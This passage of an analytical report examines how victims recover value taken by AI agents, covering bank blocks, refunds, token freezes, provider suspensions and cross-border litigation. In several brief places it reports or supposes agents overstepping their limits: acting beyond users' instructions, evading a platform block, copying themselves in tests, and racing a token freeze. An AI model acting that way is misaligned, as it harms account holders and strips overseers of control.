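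American banks have responded by blocking AI agents. Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) quotes a person in the industry as saying that transfers can't be deemed unauthorised if the customer shared the login. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) cites an Axios report that some agents inside customer accounts appeared to act beyond their instructions, which Reuters couldn't immediately verify. In November, JPMorgan also began blocking agents that shop with card details their users gave them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026).

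Wells Fargo changed its terms instead of relying only on blocking. From 24 November 2026 it treats an agent's actions as the customer's own, according to Beliūnas (2026), *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*. The new terms may matter less than they appear to, because, as Benton explains, a bank can't use an agreement to make consumers liable for more than Regulation E allows. The clause would fail if a court decided that an agent's transfer was unauthorised, and the customer would bear the loss even without the clause if the court decided that it was authorised.

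PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports a New York enforcement attorney's view that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions. Wagman suggests asking which party could have prevented the harm most cheaply, and cites the precedent of chip cards, where networks made whichever side had not adopted the technology bear certain counterfeit losses. Chargeflow notes that the UK Treasury closed a consultation on agent payments in October and had not responded by mid-November.

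### How much victims recover

Consumers with a recognised fraud claim usually get their money back. UK Finance, the British banking trade body, says customers receive a full refund in more than 98 per cent of cases of unauthorised fraud on cards and bank accounts. That figure covers only cases that the bank accepted as unauthorised, and it doesn't measure how much the banks recovered from thieves. Published win rates for contested chargebacks come mostly from companies that sell dispute services, and they leave out the many chargebacks that merchants don't contest.

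The best American evidence on bank transfers comes from the FBI's recalls. In 2025 its team handled 3,574 domestic cases involving $833 million and froze $507 million, or 61 per cent. Security Point Break (2026) reports that, with international cases included, the team froze $679 million of $1.16 billion, or 58 per cent. By subtraction, the rate for international cases was about 53 per cent.

These rates overstate how much money is frozen after a typical theft, because the team takes only cases that meet its criteria, and the average domestic case involved about $233,000. The rates also leave out victims who reported too late or not at all. Total reported losses to cybercrime in 2025 were $21 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*, and the frozen money was about 3 per cent of that. But this figure understates the rate for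 a typical theft, because the total includes much money that no bank could have recalled, such as cryptocurrency that victims sent to investment scams.

A fairer comparison is with business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a supplier or manager and gets a company to send money to the wrong account. Reported losses from it were $3 billion in 2025, according to an FBI brochure. If every case the recovery team handled had been of this kind, it would have frozen about 23 per cent of the losses. Banks also stop some transfers without the FBI's help, so the true share could be higher. Freezing money doesn't guarantee that a victim gets it all back, and some victims have to share the frozen account with others or wait for a court to release the money.

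Stablecoin issuers have frozen large sums, but it is hard to work out what share of stolen money they freeze. The analytics firm AMLBot counted $3.3 billion of Tether's tokens frozen between 2023 and 2025, compared with $109 million of Circle's. Tether froze more both because it is more willing to act and because criminals use more of its tokens. In February 2026 Tether said it had frozen about $4.2 billion of its tokens to date. Nobody knows how much stolen money passed through either company's tokens unfrozen, and the frozen amounts include the proceeds of scams and sanctions evasion as well as thefts.

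A recovery rate can be calculated for large cryptocurrency thefts, and it is low. Global Ledger, another analytics firm, found that victims recovered only 4.2 per cent of the roughly $3 billion that hackers stole in the first half of 2025. Half of that was stolen in February, when North Korean hackers took about $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, from the exchange Bybit. Two months later, Bybit's chief executive reported that investigators could still trace 69 per cent of the money but had lost track of 28 per cent, and that intermediaries had frozen less than 4 per cent.

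### Where freezes and reversals fail

Bybit's investigators could follow most of the money but couldn't stop it. An issuer might have frozen some of the stolen tokens, but the thieves exchanged them for ordinary ether and later turned much of the ether into bitcoin. Any agent with access to a decentralised exchange can do the same without being skilled at hiding money, as long as it acts quickly, because the exchange is a program that trades with anyone who pays the fee.

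Coins that seem unfreezable can occasionally be frozen. After the theft of about $290 million from the KelpDAO project in April 2026, a council with emergency powers over the Arbitrum network froze about $71 million of the ether there. The council could do this because it controlled the network's software, and Bitcoin has no equivalent body.

An issuer that can freeze a token may also choose not to. Earlier the same month, thieves took about $285 million from Drift, a trading platform, and moved more than $230 million in Circle's tokens from one blockchain to another over several hours. Circle didn't stop them. Its chief executive later said the company freezes wallets when courts or law enforcement direct it to. Tether has had a different problem, because its freezing procedure took two steps on the blockchain and the first was publicly visible. AMLBot found that owners of targeted wallets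 had moved $78 million between the two steps since 2017. An AI agent could watch continuously for the first step and try to move its tokens before the second.

Faster freezing would stop more thieves but also catch more honest users. Suppose an automatic system screens a million agent payments, of which 1,000 are thefts. If it catches 90 per cent of the thefts and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the honest payments, it would freeze 900 thefts and 4,995 honest payments, so about 85 per cent of its freezes would be mistakes. The system would freeze even more honest payments if agents behaved in ways that fraud software flags as suspicious, such as making many small purchases at four in the morning.

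People whose tokens are frozen have trouble contesting the freeze. A Texas company, Riverstone Consultancy, sued Tether for freezing about $44.7 million of its tokens at the request of Bulgarian police, alleging that the police had bypassed the proper international procedure. In 2022 Circle froze about $75,000 at addresses connected with Tornado Cash, a service that conceals the source of cryptocurrency, after the US Treasury sanctioned it. In 2024 an American appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning part of the service, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in 2025. Requiring a court order before a freeze would prevent some mistaken freezes, but it would also have given the Drift thieves more time.

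Buyers can also abuse payment reversals to take goods without paying for them. For example, a buyer's agent could obtain $40 of goods and then claim that they never arrived. If the claim succeeds 30 per cent of the time, it is worth $12 on average. Many people wouldn't spend an hour on a lie for $12, but an agent could file thousands of such claims for a few cents each. Signed mandates would help merchants answer claims that the buyer never made the purchase, but not claims that the goods never arrived. Visa is also testing a tool that uses generative AI to write merchants' replies, so software may soon write the arguments for both sides of small disputes. In the production-appropriation model, both sides' spending on those arguments counts as arming.

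Reversing a payment also can't bring back goods that the thief has used or copied. If a thief's agent spends a stolen card on 500 hours of computing, the chargeback restores the cardholder's money but leaves the cloud provider unpaid for hours that it can't resell. A buyer who reverses the payment for a dataset can keep a copy. When an agent takes data or computing time without paying, there is no payment to reverse.

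### The effect on the asset route

The evidence suggests very different values of a, the chance that the asset route succeeds, for different rails. If the chance of noticing a taking stays at 0.9 and the person route still succeeds 21 per cent of the time, the protected share and the level of arming (with R = 100 and m = 1) are roughly as follows:

| Evidence | a | Protected share s | Arming |
|---|---|---|---|
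| Transfers that the FBI's team took on | 0.58 | 0.60 | 20 |
| All reported losses to business email compromise | 0.23 | 0.35 | 32 |
| The Bybit theft | 0.04 | 0.22 | 39 |

The earlier guess of 0.24 is therefore reasonable for ordinary bank transfers and far too high for cryptocurrency that a thief can convert. All three values treat frozen money as returned to its owner, so they are on the high side.

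Card refunds don't fit in the table, because the money usually comes from a shop or a bank while the thief keeps the proceeds. This makes a large difference to arming. Suppose no stolen output ever returns, but a bank refunds every victim in full. Party 1 then keeps the value of its own output whatever happens, and gains whatever it takes from party 2:

W1 = B1 + p1 B2

With two equal parties, R = 100 and m = 1, the equilibrium condition is (100 − G)/4G = 1, which gives G = 20. Arming falls from 50 to 20 because owners no longer need to defend anything. It would fall to zero if all the money came back from the thieves. Each party produces 80 and takes 40 from the other, so the bank pays out 80, half of everything the two parties make. No bank could afford that for long without raising its fees, refusing refunds or, as American banks have begun to do, keeping agents out.

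## Cutting off an agent's computing power and access

Several other kinds of firm have the same power as the banks that keep agents out. An agent needs a model to choose its actions, a computer to run on, a network connection and somewhere to act. It usually gets at least one of these from an intermediary.

The small import firm's agent, which drained another customer's balance on a trading site, might use a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, run on a server rented from Amazon and trade through an account at the site. Any of those companies could stop it, at least for a while.

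| Intermediary | How it can stop the agent | Records it may hold | What the agent needs to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Ban the account or revoke its API keys | Prompts, outputs, payment details | Another account or another model |
| Cloud host | Suspend the account or shut down the server | Logins, billing, network traffic, the server's disk | Another server and a copy of its files |
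| Network or domain firm | Block traffic or suspend a domain name | The subscriber's or registrant's details | A new connection or domain name |
| Platform where the agent acts | Close the account or block the agent | Logins and transactions | A new account or a better disguise |

Stopping the agent prevents further thefts but doesn't return the money, and it can make recovery harder. If the agent moved the money into a cryptocurrency wallet and kept the only key on its rented server, no one can recover the money once the host wipes the disk.

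Stolen computing power and access are exceptions. If a thief runs agents on someone else's cloud account, revoking the stolen key gives the owner back the rest of the quota, but not the hours already used.

Losing an account can also work as a punishment. A shell company with no assets has nothing for a court to take, but its agent still needs a computer to run on. The threat deters a business that depends on its account much more than a thief who can quickly open another one.

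### From complaint to appeal

A suspension usually starts with a complaint from a victim or an alert from the provider's monitoring. A victim who complains to a cloud host needs the internet address the agent used and the exact time, because the host may give the same address to another customer an hour later. The trading site's logs should contain both.

The provider then looks at its own evidence. A model provider can often read what the customer asked the agent to do. A cloud host sees payments, logins and traffic, but doesn't normally look inside customers' servers. Some of this evidence is soon deleted. In 2025, for example, OpenAI normally kept logs of business customers' requests for no more than 30 days.

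American authorities can make a provider preserve records for 90 days, and then another 90, while they seek a court order. A private victim can only ask the provider to keep the records and then try to get a subpoena. A civil subpoena can produce a customer's name and billing details, but US law generally stops providers from handing over the contents of stored communications in response to one. A careful host copies the server's disk before shutting the server down, since the shutdown might otherwise destroy the best evidence of the theft.

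The standard contracts of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and OpenAI give them wide discretion to cut off customers without first holding a hearing. AWS can suspend a customer as soon as it gives notice if it decides that the customer's use endangers anyone's security, could be fraudulent or exposes AWS to liability. It also asks customers to answer abuse reports within 24 hours and may suspend those who don't. Google Cloud normally gives customers 24 hours to correct a breach of its acceptable-use rules, but can act at once if they threaten its service or other users. OpenAI's terms let it ban users if their use could harm anyone.

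Appeals usually go back to the company that made the decision. OpenAI and Anthropic let banned users ask for a review, and Google Cloud will explain a suspension on request unless the law forbids it. A customer whose appeal fails can sue or, under many contracts, go to arbitration.

The best-documented bans of AI agents took days. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, using its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organisations. The AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and warning the targets. The hackers had already broken into a few of the organisations, and banning the accounts could not recover the data they had copied. A month earlier, Anthropic had described a criminal who used the same tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms.

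Reports like these show that model providers can catch thieves that no victim has identified, but not how many they miss. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, but that total includes scams and influence campaigns as well as hacking, and there is no estimate of how many networks are still operating.

### Replacement accounts, stolen keys and resellers

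Banning an account does little to stop an offender who can immediately use another. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which could help them train their own models. According to Anthropic, the companies used services that resell access to its models, including one that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned.

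Servers are also easy to replace. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, noted in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) that foreign hackers can quickly move from one American server to another. It added that foreign resellers of American cloud services might not keep track of who their customers are. A court order to the American company might then produce only the reseller's name.

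A thief can also use an account that belongs to someone else. In 2024, Microsoft found that a group had stolen API keys from customers of its Azure OpenAI service, bypassed the safety controls and resold the access. Microsoft sued that December, and the court let it seize a website central to the scheme. When a key is stolen, the provider can stop the thief by revoking it. Suspending the whole account would also shut down the victim's own software.

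Suspensions raise the protected share much less when many suspended agents resume from another account. Suppose suspensions come early enough to prevent half of what thieving agents would have taken, and the original worked example's protected share of 0.36 applies to the rest. The protected share rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.68, and arming falls from 32 to 16. But if four in five thieves immediately resume this way, suspensions prevent only a tenth of the takings, so the protected share is about 0.42 and arming about 29.

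### Checking who rents the computers

Providers could make replacement harder by checking customers' identities, as banks already must under know-your-customer rules. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed similar rules for companies that rent out computing power in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim and colleagues, extends the idea, describing compute providers as intermediaries between governments and AI developers that can keep records, verify customers' identities, estimate how much computing power they use and work out roughly what they use it for.

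Both papers are mainly about the most powerful AI models. Egan and Heim's scheme would apply above a threshold of computing power, and a thief's agent would need far less.

The US government's proposal of January 2024 would have covered smaller customers, because its identity checks had no such threshold. The text in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* would have required an American cloud company to collect a foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address and telephone number, and to verify the customer's identity before opening an account. The company would also have had to identify anyone who controlled a corporate customer or owned at least a quarter of it.

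Each company would have needed procedures for refusing, restricting or closing accounts when it couldn't verify a customer, and a way to help honest customers who failed the checks. It would also have had to keep its records for at least two years after an account closed and make sure its foreign resellers ran similar checks.

If a foreign thief had rented a server under these rules, police could have taken the agent's internet address to the host and obtained a verified name. A private victim would probably have needed a court order, because hosts had to protect the records from outsiders. The rules would have helped less against an American thief, because a host had no further duties once it had concluded that a customer and its owners were American.

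Some commenters on an earlier version predicted that hackers would be able to avoid the checks. The best hackers probably would, but imperfect checks can still be useful. Cloud companies told the bureau that they normally required an email address and a means of payment. Someone who needs 20,000 accounts would find it much harder to get 20,000 convincing identities than 20,000 email addresses.

The industry had other objections. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, complained that the proposal covered an incoherent range of services and ignored the limits on what providers know about their customers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that good cybersecurity practice would counter abuse better than identity checks. The proposal partly addressed this by offering exemptions to companies with strong programmes for deterring abuse. Such programmes may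 stop more attacks than identity checks, but they don't identify anyone a victim could sue.

The government had not adopted the rule by March 2025, when AGORA collected its text. The rule was based on two executive orders, and President Trump had revoked the one on AI that January. The other, from 2021, contains the basic requirement to identify foreign customers. A presidential notice from March 2026 still lists the 2021 order among the measures against foreign hacking, so the government may have the authority to revive the identity checks.

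### The November 2026 rule on remote use of chips

The United States has since adopted a narrower rule about who may use advanced chips remotely. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the government had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy restricted chips could therefore rent them in another country.

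Under the new rule, which took effect on 19 November, a company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits it handles in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

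Data centres therefore have to find out who ultimately owns their customers and add up how much computing power the restricted ones use. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule calls for "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership. A data centre that was already over the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or it risks losing access to additional chips. An earlier Bureau of Industry and Security rule, from January 2026, made some export licences conditional on customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access.

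These checks concern nationality and scale, so a data centre could comply fully and still rent one chip to a thief, even if the thief is Chinese. The checks might help victims indirectly, because a data centre that has investigated who owns its customers will have better records when a court asks for them.

### Agents that no provider can switch off

Some hosts, known in the security industry as bulletproof hosts, charge extra to ignore complaints. In February 2025, the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on one of them, Zservers, for supplying servers to the LockBit ransomware gang. Other networks can refuse to carry traffic from such a host, but this also cuts off any honest customers it has. Many of these hosts operate from countries whose courts won't help victims.

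A thief can avoid model providers by downloading an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to use. Nobody can then ban the thief's account or read the agent's prompts. A small model will run on a good home computer. The largest ones need several data-centre chips, which most people would have to rent, so a cloud host may still be able to stop an agent when the model's developer cannot. Some models have also copied themselves to other computers in controlled tests.

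If the thief owns the hardware as well, only the network provider and the platforms can still cut the agent off. The network provider sees mostly encrypted traffic, so it can't easily distinguish theft from shopping. Egan and Heim suggest their scheme could extend to companies' in-house computers, but only to those above the threshold.

The platform is then best placed to help the victim, but it can have trouble keeping an agent out. Amazon alleged in its lawsuit against Perplexity that it blocked the Comet assistant in August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to get around the block. Amazon could at least sue Perplexity, a known company with an office and a bank account. An anonymous thief running an open-weight model at home would be harder to sue and could change the agent's disguise as often as necessary.

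### Private firms as judges

Providers can act quickly because they don't have to prove anything to a court first. Critics object that this makes a private company investigator, judge and enforcer at once, often with a financial interest in the result. A provider that keeps a thief as a customer may face lawsuits and bad publicity, while one that wrongly suspends a small business loses only that customer's fees. Providers with these incentives will tend to be too quick to suspend small customers and too slow to suspend large ones.

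Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, which runs a large Indian oil refinery and is part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the company on 18 July 2025. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court that month, saying that Microsoft had cut it off from its own data and from tools covered by "fully paid-up licences", according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). In a statement quoted in WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025), Nayara accused Microsoft of acting solely on its own "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions.

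By 30 July, Microsoft had restored the services. Nayara withdrew its case that day, and the court left it free to return if the problem recurred (Yadav, 2025, *Nayara Withdraws Lawsuit as Microsoft Restores Services*). Nayara later described the outcome as a decision in its favour, according to WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025), but the judge never had to decide whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend the services.

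The harm done by the suspension is also unclear. Nayara reduced the refinery's output that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the cut to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. The lawsuit may well have led Microsoft to restore service sooner. A small firm without lawyers ready to go to court might have waited much longer.

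AWS suspended the social network Parler in January 2021 over violent posts. Parler asked a US federal court to order its service restored, and the judge refused within two weeks. AWS's contract allowed the suspension, and Parler appeared to have broken it. A customer who relies on contract law has only the protection that the provider agreed to give.

Defenders of private enforcement reply that customers accepted the terms, and that an agent can keep stealing while a court considers the evidence. This is a good argument for short suspensions that affect only the suspected agent. Suppose a complaint has an 80 per cent chance of being right, and a guilty agent would steal $1,000 an hour. Stopping it saves $800 an hour on average. If suspending the whole account would cost an honest firm $5,000 an hour, the average harm from mistakes is $1,000 an hour, so the host should wait for better evidence.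 If the host can stop only the accused agent, at a cost of $500 an hour to an honest firm, the average harm is $100 an hour and it should act at once. But it can do this only if it can tell the firm's agents apart, and often it can't.

Easy suspensions would also give agents a new way to attack one another. A trading agent could get a competitor suspended by filing false complaints, then take its customers while it was offline. Making and answering such complaints would be another form of arming. A provider could reduce the problem by penalising people who complain dishonestly, but it would need to know who they were.

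Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting company that suspends a customer over illegal or prohibited content generally has to give reasons. Larger online platforms must also offer an internal appeal with a person involved in the decision, but ordinary cloud hosts don't have to. A suspension for theft by an agent might not count as a decision about content. If it doesn't, the customer has to rely on the contract or, like Nayara, go to court.

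## Enforcing across borders

Going to court is much harder when the taker, the computer and the victim are in three different countries. Suppose the import firm is Spanish, its agent runs on a rented server in Virginia, and the agent takes £400,000 worth of tokens and a confidential price list from a company in Leeds. Even if the Leeds company has traced the agent to the firm and has a good claim, it still has to find a court that will hear the case, work out which country's law applies, deliver the papers, get evidence from the American hosting company and persuade a Spanish court to enforce the judgment.

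### Choosing a court and a law

The Leeds company can sue in Spain, because courts generally accept claims against firms based in their own country. To sue in England, it needs a judge's permission to serve the claim on a foreign defendant. The judge will look for a serious case, a recognised link with England and a good reason to hold the trial there. Recognised links include loss suffered in England and property located there. Tokens on a blockchain have no obvious location, but English judges have usually placed them where their owner lives or is based, which helps local victims. Renting a server in Virginia probably wouldn't give a court there the power to hear a claim against the Spanish firm, though the court could order the host to produce evidence.

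An English court won't always apply English law. For most wrongs it applies the law of the country where the damage occurred, which here is probably England. For questions of ownership, the traditional rule is to apply the law of the place where the thing is, which is again hard to apply to a token because it has no obvious location. The Law Commission's *Digital assets and electronic trade documents in private international law* sets out a June 2025 proposal that, for wholly decentralised systems, courts stop looking for a single applicable law and aim for a just outcome. They would consider factors such as the parties' legitimate expectations and the terms of any protocol they had signed up to. This would spare judges an artificial search but make ownership harder to predict.

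The outcome of a case can depend on which country's law the court applies. Law360's *Chinese Law To Govern Fraud Victims' £5B Bitcoin Claim* reports that a London court chose Chinese law to determine whether fraud victims are owed a share of more than £5 billion in seized cryptocurrency. That choice improved the United Kingdom's chances of keeping the money.

The company then has to deliver its papers. Under the Hague Service Convention of 1965, which has more than 80 members, it can send them through an official authority in Spain, usually with a translation. An English court can enter judgment without confirmation of delivery, but only after at least six months. The treaty doesn't apply when nobody knows the defendant's address.

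### Evidence in another country

The most useful evidence against the import firm may be on the server in Virginia. A US statute lets the Leeds company ask a federal court to order the host to produce evidence for a foreign lawsuit, even one the company hasn't started yet. The judge can refuse, and the usual limit on disclosing stored communications still applies.

Police can get more, but they often have to go through mutual legal assistance, in which one government formally asks another for evidence. A Council of Europe committee found in 2014 that replies typically took between six and 24 months and that investigators abandoned many requests. A review group appointed by President Obama estimated in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. Both figures are old, and governments have since tried to speed up the process.

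The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty, has about 80 members, including the United States, Britain and Japan but not China, India or Russia. Each member runs a 24-hour contact point, and police can ask another member to preserve data for at least 60 days while they prepare a formal request. Preservation stops a host from deleting an AI agent's logs, but the police still have to wait to read them.

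The US CLOUD Act of 2018 avoids some of that wait. It requires American companies to obey valid US orders for data they control, even data stored abroad. It also allows agreements under which foreign authorities can send orders directly to American companies. Britain's agreement took effect in October 2022 and Australia's in January 2024. British authorities had made about 20,000 requests by October 2024, nearly all of them for surveillance in criminal and security investigations. A company suing a thief can't use these agreements.

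The United Nations adopted its own cybercrime convention in December 2024, and more than 60 countries signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi the following October. It takes effect only after 40 countries ratify it. Supporters want it to bring in countries that have stayed out of the Budapest Convention. Critics, including human rights groups and technology companies, object that it covers sharing electronic evidence about any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, so governments could use it to gather evidence against journalists and dissidents.

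### Enforcing a judgment where the money is

Under the Hague Judgments Convention of 2019, a court in one member country must enforce a qualifying judgment from another without retrying the case. The HCCH, the organisation behind the treaty, lists 32 countries where the convention is in force. They are every EU member except Denmark, plus Britain, Ukraine, Uruguay, Albania, Montenegro and Andorra. The United States, Russia and Israel have signed but not ratified it, and China hasn't signed.

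An English judgment in the Leeds company's favour would probably not qualify for enforcement under the treaty, even though Britain and Spain both belong to it. The treaty's text, reproduced in *The Recognition and Enforcement of Judgments (2019 Hague Convention etc.) Regulations 2024* (2024), covers a claim outside contract if it concerns death, injury or damage to tangible property and the harmful act took place in the country whose court gave judgment. Tokens aren't tangible, and the import firm acted in Spain. The judgment could still qualify if the firm accepted the English court's authority or defended the case without disputing that authority, but a thief with good legal advice would avoid doing either.

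The treaty excludes privacy and intellectual property matters, which is another problem when data is stolen. It also excludes interim orders, so it can't be used to enforce an English asset freeze in Spain.

The company might persuade a Spanish court to enforce the English judgment under national law, which the treaty permits. Suing in Spain from the start would be safer, because a judgment from the defendant's home country qualifies in every other member. Doing so may be worthwhile for £400,000, but not for £5,000 once the company has paid for Spanish lawyers and translations.

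All this makes the person route less likely to succeed. In the original worked example, it worked 21 per cent of the time and the protected share was 0.36. Suppose victims of foreign takers get the foreign evidence they need in time in 40 per cent of cases, and courts where the takers have assets then enforce half of the judgments. The person route then works only about 4 per cent of the time, and the protected share falls to 0.24. The penalty needed to deter taking rises from 3.4 to about 20 times the gain. But under the Hague treaty, a court can refuse to enforce damages that exceed the victim's actual loss, so a taker with no assets in the country that imposed the penalty might never pay it.

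Arbitration awards are much easier to enforce abroad than court judgments. More than 170 countries belong to the New York Convention of 1958, under which national courts enforce the decisions of private arbitrators. But arbitrators get their authority from an agreement between the parties, and a thief and a victim usually have no such agreement. A platform could solve this for its customers by making them all agree to arbitrate disputes with one another, under terms broad enough to cover theft. If the import firm and the Leeds company had both accepted such terms at the trading site, the company might be able to enforce an award in far more countries than an English judgment.

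| Instrument | What it provides | Membership | Main limit for the Leeds company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Service Convention | Delivery of court papers | More than 80 countries | The company must know the defendant's address |
| Hague Judgments Convention | Enforcement of judgments | 32 countries | Few home judgments about stolen tokens qualify |
| New York Convention | Enforcement of arbitration awards | More than 170 countries | The taker must have agreed to arbitrate |
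| Budapest Convention | Police cooperation and preservation of data | About 80 countries | Only authorities investigating crimes can use it |
| CLOUD Act agreements | Direct orders to companies | The United States with Britain and with Australia | The same |
| UN cybercrime convention | Sharing of electronic evidence | More than 60 initial signatories; 40 must ratify | The same |

### Suing someone nobody can name

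If the company had not traced the agent, it could start an English claim against "persons unknown" and describe the defendants by what they did. Fetch.ai, a developer of software agents, did this in 2021. Hackers had broken into its account at the exchange Binance and sold its assets to other accounts far below their value, costing Fetch.ai about $2.6 million. The High Court granted orders against three groups: the fraudsters, people who had received assets without paying full price, and people who had received them innocently. It also ordered Binance to disclose information about the accounts.

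A court can act against someone whose name it doesn't know, but it normally needs a way to tell them about the claim. In 2019, the UK Supreme Court refused to let a claimant sue an unidentified hit-and-run driver, largely because nobody could serve papers on the driver. A thief who uses a cryptocurrency wallet can be sent papers there. In June 2022, a New York court let the exchange LCX, which had lost nearly $8 million to hackers, send the thieves' wallet a token containing a link to the court papers. An English judge soon allowed the same method for Fabrizio D'Aloia, a victim of a fake trading site.

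The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an American regulator, went further that year when it sued Ooki DAO, an online organisation that its token holders ran by voting. The regulator submitted its court papers through the help chat box on the organisation's website and posted a notice in its online forum. The judge accepted this as valid service. Nobody appeared for Ooki DAO, and in 2023 the court ordered it to pay about $644,000 and shut down its website.

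These methods show that the papers reached a wallet or a website, but not that a person read them. If an agent runs the wallet alone, its principal may never know about the case. A foreign court can later refuse to enforce a judgment if the defendant didn't get notice in time to prepare a defence.

The most useful order is often one that makes an exchange reveal who opened an account. Since October 2022, English rules have made it easier to serve such orders on exchanges abroad. The Law Commission has proposed a free-standing information order, which would help victims of hacking or fraud find their tokens or the perpetrators without first showing that their claim has one of the currently recognised links with England. A foreign exchange might still ignore the order, or might name a customer who sold their identity to the thief.

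Nobody knows the overall success rate, because courts publish their orders more often than the amounts victims recover, and many cases end in private settlements. The known results vary widely. In 2022 an English court ordered the exchange Huobi to hand over about 90 bitcoin that a fraudster had taken from Gary Jones. LCX got an order freezing about $1.3 million of its losses. D'Aloia lost his claim against the Thai exchange Bitkub in 2024 because he couldn't prove that his own tokens had reached its wallet.

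Police have made some much larger recoveries. In 2022, American agents seized about 94,000 of the nearly 120,000 bitcoin that a hacker had stolen from the exchange Bitfinex. They found the keys in a file in his online storage account. But the seizure came more than five years after the theft, and the hacker lived in New York, where American agents could easily use a search warrant.

### Tornado Cash and software without a controller

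Even a court with plenty of power over people may be unable to stop a program. Tornado Cash is a cryptocurrency service that mixes users' deposits so that outsiders can't easily trace a withdrawal to its depositor. Its central programs run on the Ethereum blockchain, and in 2020 its developers gave up their ability to change or remove them. The US Treasury sanctioned the service in 2022, partly because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money.

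Six users sued the Treasury, which had based its sanctions on a law that lets it block property in which foreigners have an interest. In 2024 an appeal court ruled against the Treasury, holding that the unchangeable programs weren't property because nobody could own them or stop anyone else from using them. The judges noted that the sanctions hadn't made the programs unavailable to North Korea.

Prosecutors had more success against the developers. A Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering in 2024. The next year, a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on charges of laundering and breaking sanctions. The cases may deter other developers from releasing similar software, but they couldn't shut down Tornado Cash, which runs on thousands of computers around the world.

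An AI agent would be almost as hard to control as Tornado Cash if nobody held its keys and it paid its own bills. But if the agent depends on rented chips, courts would have a target they lacked in that case, provided they can find the computer and it is in a country that will help.

### What international trade shows

Merchants in different countries trade on a huge scale without a common government. Leeson (2008), in *How Important is State Enforcement for Trade?*, used the New York Convention to estimate how much state enforcement adds to trade. He studied trade between 157 countries from 1950 to 1999, as countries joined the convention at different times. His gravity model predicts trade between two countries from their incomes and the distance between them, and controls for shared languages, colonial history and trade agreements.

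Trade was 38 per cent higher when both countries belonged to the convention and 15 per cent higher when only one did. The 38 per cent increase is about the same as the effect of sharing a language, while a regional trade agreement raised trade by 164 per cent. Taken literally, the 38 per cent estimate implies that nearly three quarters of the trade between two members would continue without the convention.

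The estimate isn't very secure. When Leeson allowed for changes over time in each country's general tendency to trade, two members traded about 23 per cent less than two non-members. He suggests that countries may join because their trade is doing badly. Gil-Pareja, Llorca-Vivero and Paniagua (*Trade law and trade flows*, 2020) repeated the estimate with newer methods and data up to 2013, and found no significant effect on average. When they let the effect vary with the income gap between the two countries, the convention raised trade by about 19 per cent between equally rich countries. By their figures, the gain disappears when one country is about four times as rich as the other.

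Gil-Pareja's team also found a larger effect between countries more than 7,000 kilometres apart, where it is harder for traders to learn about each other's courts. As a check, they tested the Hague Service Convention, which deals with delivering legal papers and doesn't resolve disputes. They found no significant effect on average and no sign of the same benefit for distant countries. This makes it more likely that enforceable arbitration itself helps trade, though the size of the benefit is uncertain.

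These results suggest that agents whose principals are in different countries can probably do a lot of business without court enforcement, especially if they deal with the same partners repeatedly. But the merchants in these studies chose their partners and wanted to trade again. An anonymous agent that breaks into an account has no such relationship to lose, so the protected share can't be estimated from the trade figures.

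The International Chamber of Commerce, which runs the best-known arbitration court, estimates that losers comply voluntarily with 90 per cent of its awards. As Leeson points out, they may comply because they know a national court would otherwise force them to. Such arbitration is also designed for large disputes. In 2001 only about 1 per cent of the chamber's cases involved less than $50,000, and nearly a quarter involved more than $10 million. Agents that trade a few dollars' worth of data will need a much cheaper way to resolve disputes.

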